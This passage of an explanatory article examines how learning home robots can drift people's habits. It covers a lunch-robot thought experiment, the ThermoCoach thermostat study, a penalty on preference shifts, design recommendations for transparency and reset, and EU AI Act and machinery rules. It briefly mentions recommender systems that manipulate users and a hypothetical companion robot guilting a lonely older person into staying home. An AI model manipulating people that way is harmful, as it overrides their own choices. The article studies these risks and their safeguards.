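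Eight of the 13 ThermoCoach households adopted a new schedule. Across all three groups, 15 of the 36 households interviewed had been keeping their homes at one temperature all day. All six of those that received suggestions changed their schedules, and none of the other nine did.

This is good evidence that a suggestion can change a settled habit with the person's agreement. It is weaker evidence that asking works better than automating, because ThermoCoach planned around when people were at home, while the Nest learned from how they adjusted the temperature. A fairer test would apply ThermoCoach's schedules automatically in some homes and only suggest them in others. The deployment also lasted only 12 weeks, and the University of Virginia (2015) reported that a longer study covering several seasons was still being planned.

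When the system asked people to approve its suggestions, they could supply facts that its sensors had missed. A woman with pet rabbits thought a suggested setting of 87°F was far too high, and another woman, who was having hot flashes, vetoed warmer nights. But people could also accept a schedule without understanding what it would do. One woman kept overriding an 83°F setting without realising that it came from the schedule she had chosen. She suggested that the system email people who keep overriding their schedules.

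A menu also steers people, since designers choose what is on it, and all of ThermoCoach's new options saved energy. Still, the household could see what would change. The lunch robot could do something similar by telling its owner, "You used to eat at 12:30 and now eat at 12:20," and offering both times. The owner would have to answer one question every month or so.

### A penalty for changing people

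Designers could also give the robot a penalty for moving people away from a reference behaviour. The lunch robot might try to minimise

(serving time − mealtime)² + *λ*(mealtime − reference time)²

where *λ* is the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the robot and the person could settle at 12:10 or 12:20 with no prediction error. If the reference is 12:30, any *λ* above zero makes 12:30 the best place to settle.

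This penalty works until the person changes for their own reasons. Suppose a new job moves their preferred lunchtime to 1:30, and they eat halfway between that time and the serving time. With *λ* = 1 and the old reference, the robot minimizes its cost by continuing to serve at 12:30. The penalty meant to protect the person then leads them to eat at 1:00, half an hour earlier than they would like.

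A better reference would be what the person would do today without the robot, but nobody can observe that while the robot is running. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* estimates it with a model trained on past behaviour. In tests with simulated users, recommenders penalized for shifting users away from this estimate avoided manipulating them and still kept them engaged. No study seems to have tried this with a household robot.

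Even with a perfect estimate, the penalty would also apply to welcome changes, such as a wearer learning from an exoskeleton to walk more efficiently.

### Seeing, correcting and resetting

Andriella and colleagues recommend that people should be able to see, override and delete what a personalised robot has learned. They want robots to disclose their conclusions about a person as well as the data they collect. A rehabilitation patient who could see that the robot had concluded "can manage only easy exercises" could object and ask for harder ones. They also recommend signals that show when a robot is recording, separate privacy settings for different situations, and human approval before the robot starts helping in ways that might make someone less independent.

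A robot's memory is easier to check when it is stored as written rules rather than as neural network weights, but someone still has to read the rules. In Wang and Srivastava's simulation, the readable notes wrongly recorded a sick resident's glass as belonging in the bedroom, and someone in the household would have had to notice the mistake.

Resetting has a more basic limit, because it erases the robot's adaptation but not the person's. Suppose the lunch robot and its owner have drifted from 12:30 to 12:20, and the owner restores the factory setting of 12:00. The owner's habit is still 12:20, so at the same learning rates as before, the two settle at about 12:13, even further from the original 12:30. A button that restored the person's original time would be more useful, but the robot would need to have recorded that time before it served its first meal.

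Keeping such a record conflicts with another recommendation from Andriella and colleagues, that robots forget outdated information to protect privacy. Storing only a single lunchtime would be a reasonable compromise. The researchers also ask who in a shared home should be allowed to see the robot's data, since a log kept to help one person could reveal private information about another.

### Does the robot need to personalise at all?

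Andriella and colleagues suggest first asking whether personalisation is worthwhile, because leaving it out avoids the risk of the robot building a wrong model of someone. If it is worthwhile, they suggest limiting it to what the task needs. In their example, a robot that gives memory exercises to older people with mild cognitive impairment adapts only the difficulty, the reminders and the encouragement. Users can choose other exercises or switch the adaptation off, and therapists regularly inspect the robot's model of each person.

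They also recommend that robots sometimes try an action their model doesn't rate highest. The rehabilitation robot could occasionally offer a harder exercise to find out whether it had underestimated the patient, though the patient would fail some of these exercises. Surprises can also distress some autistic children, so Andriella and colleagues advise introducing changes gradually, with help from carers or clinicians.

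The other recommendations are to restrict emotional appeals unless the user has agreed to them, to audit models regularly for bias, and to settle in advance who is responsible for harm. The memory-exercise robot is a hypothetical example, so nobody knows yet how much these measures would reduce drift.

### What EU law prohibits

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has banned certain AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The ban applies only if the system substantially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

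A separate ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. It applies only when the AI substantially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, whether or not the AI deceives them. A companion robot that made a lonely older person feel guilty about going out might break these rules, but one that moved lunch by ten minutes would not.

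Under Article 15, if a high-risk system keeps learning after it goes on sale, its developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs influence its future inputs. This rule fits the rehabilitation robot that underestimates a disabled patient's ability and then learns from the easy exercises it sets, but it fits the lunch robot poorly because that robot's predictions become accurate and may not be unfair to anyone.

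### Which home robots are high-risk?

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs assessment by an outside body, or a safety component of such a product. Systems with certain uses, such as recognising emotions, are on a separate high-risk list.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for both groups. It also specified that AI used only for convenience, automation or similar purposes unrelated to safety is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger someone. For home robots, this probably means:

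| Example | High-risk? | When duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Software that learns when to serve lunch | No, if it only provides convenience | No high-risk duties |
| AI that stops a robot arm before it hits someone | Yes, if machinery rules require an outside assessment | By 2 August 2028, through the Machinery Regulation |
| AI in a rehabilitation robot sold as a medical device | Likely, if medical rules require an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
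| AI that reads a person's emotions from their face | Probably | 2 December 2027 |

Many domestic appliances fall under the rules for low-voltage or radio equipment instead of the Machinery Regulation. Models already on sale when the duties start are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

The amendment also lets companies process sensitive personal data to correct bias in AI that isn't high-risk, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", but it doesn't require them to look for such bias.

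### Machinery rules and robot standards

The Omnibus moved most AI duties for machinery out of the AI Act. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself takes effect on 20 January 2027 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act. They must still assess risks, and the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises them to consider the latest science and technology.

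The Machinery Regulation already has rules for "self-evolving behaviour", which includes behaviour that changes through machine learning. Manufacturers must consider foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. These requirements concern safety, so a lunch robot could meet them all and still move a person's lunch by half an hour.

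ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots published in 2014, also concentrates on physical hazards, including those caused by a robot's wrong decisions. The engineering association IEEE began a project, P7008, on nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. The project defines nudges as suggestions or manipulations designed to influence people, so it seems not to cover a drift that nobody designed.

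### Should the law go further?

A gradual change of habit can therefore fall outside all these rules. It may involve no manipulation, biased output or physical danger, and the software behind it may not be high-risk. Data protection law gives people rights over the robot's log, but doesn't cover the robot's effect on their habits.

The public debate over the Omnibus was about other risks. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that machinery has lost binding AI safeguards until 2028, citing a forklift whose automatic brake fails to recognise a person. It argues that those who design, make and deploy the technology should be responsible for its safety. The same reasoning supports requiring them to look for changes in users' habits, since a manufacturer could measure a drift of a minute a day across thousands of homes that a single household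 can't easily detect.

Raposo (2026), however, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed the problem. Caroli (2026) reports in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the European Parliament wanted to exempt several kinds of regulated product because a second layer of rules would duplicate work and add costs. A duty to measure habits would add more costs, and companies would have to monitor people more closely to comply.

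A duty to *prevent* habit changes would be harder to defend. It could rule out the prompts that help Brian Marquis wash, or ThermoCoach's suggestions. It might also backfire, because the simplest way for a manufacturer to comply would be to switch off the robot's learning, and in the lunch example the robot that never learned changed the person's habit the most.

A duty to measure and disclose would avoid this problem. The manufacturer would record a short baseline, tell people in minutes or degrees how their routine had changed, and offer to reverse the change. The Commission must publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how companies should monitor high-risk AI after sale, and could include these measures. The guidance would still not cover the lunch robot. A wider duty could start with robots for people who may struggle to notice or report a change, such as young children and people with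 dementia.
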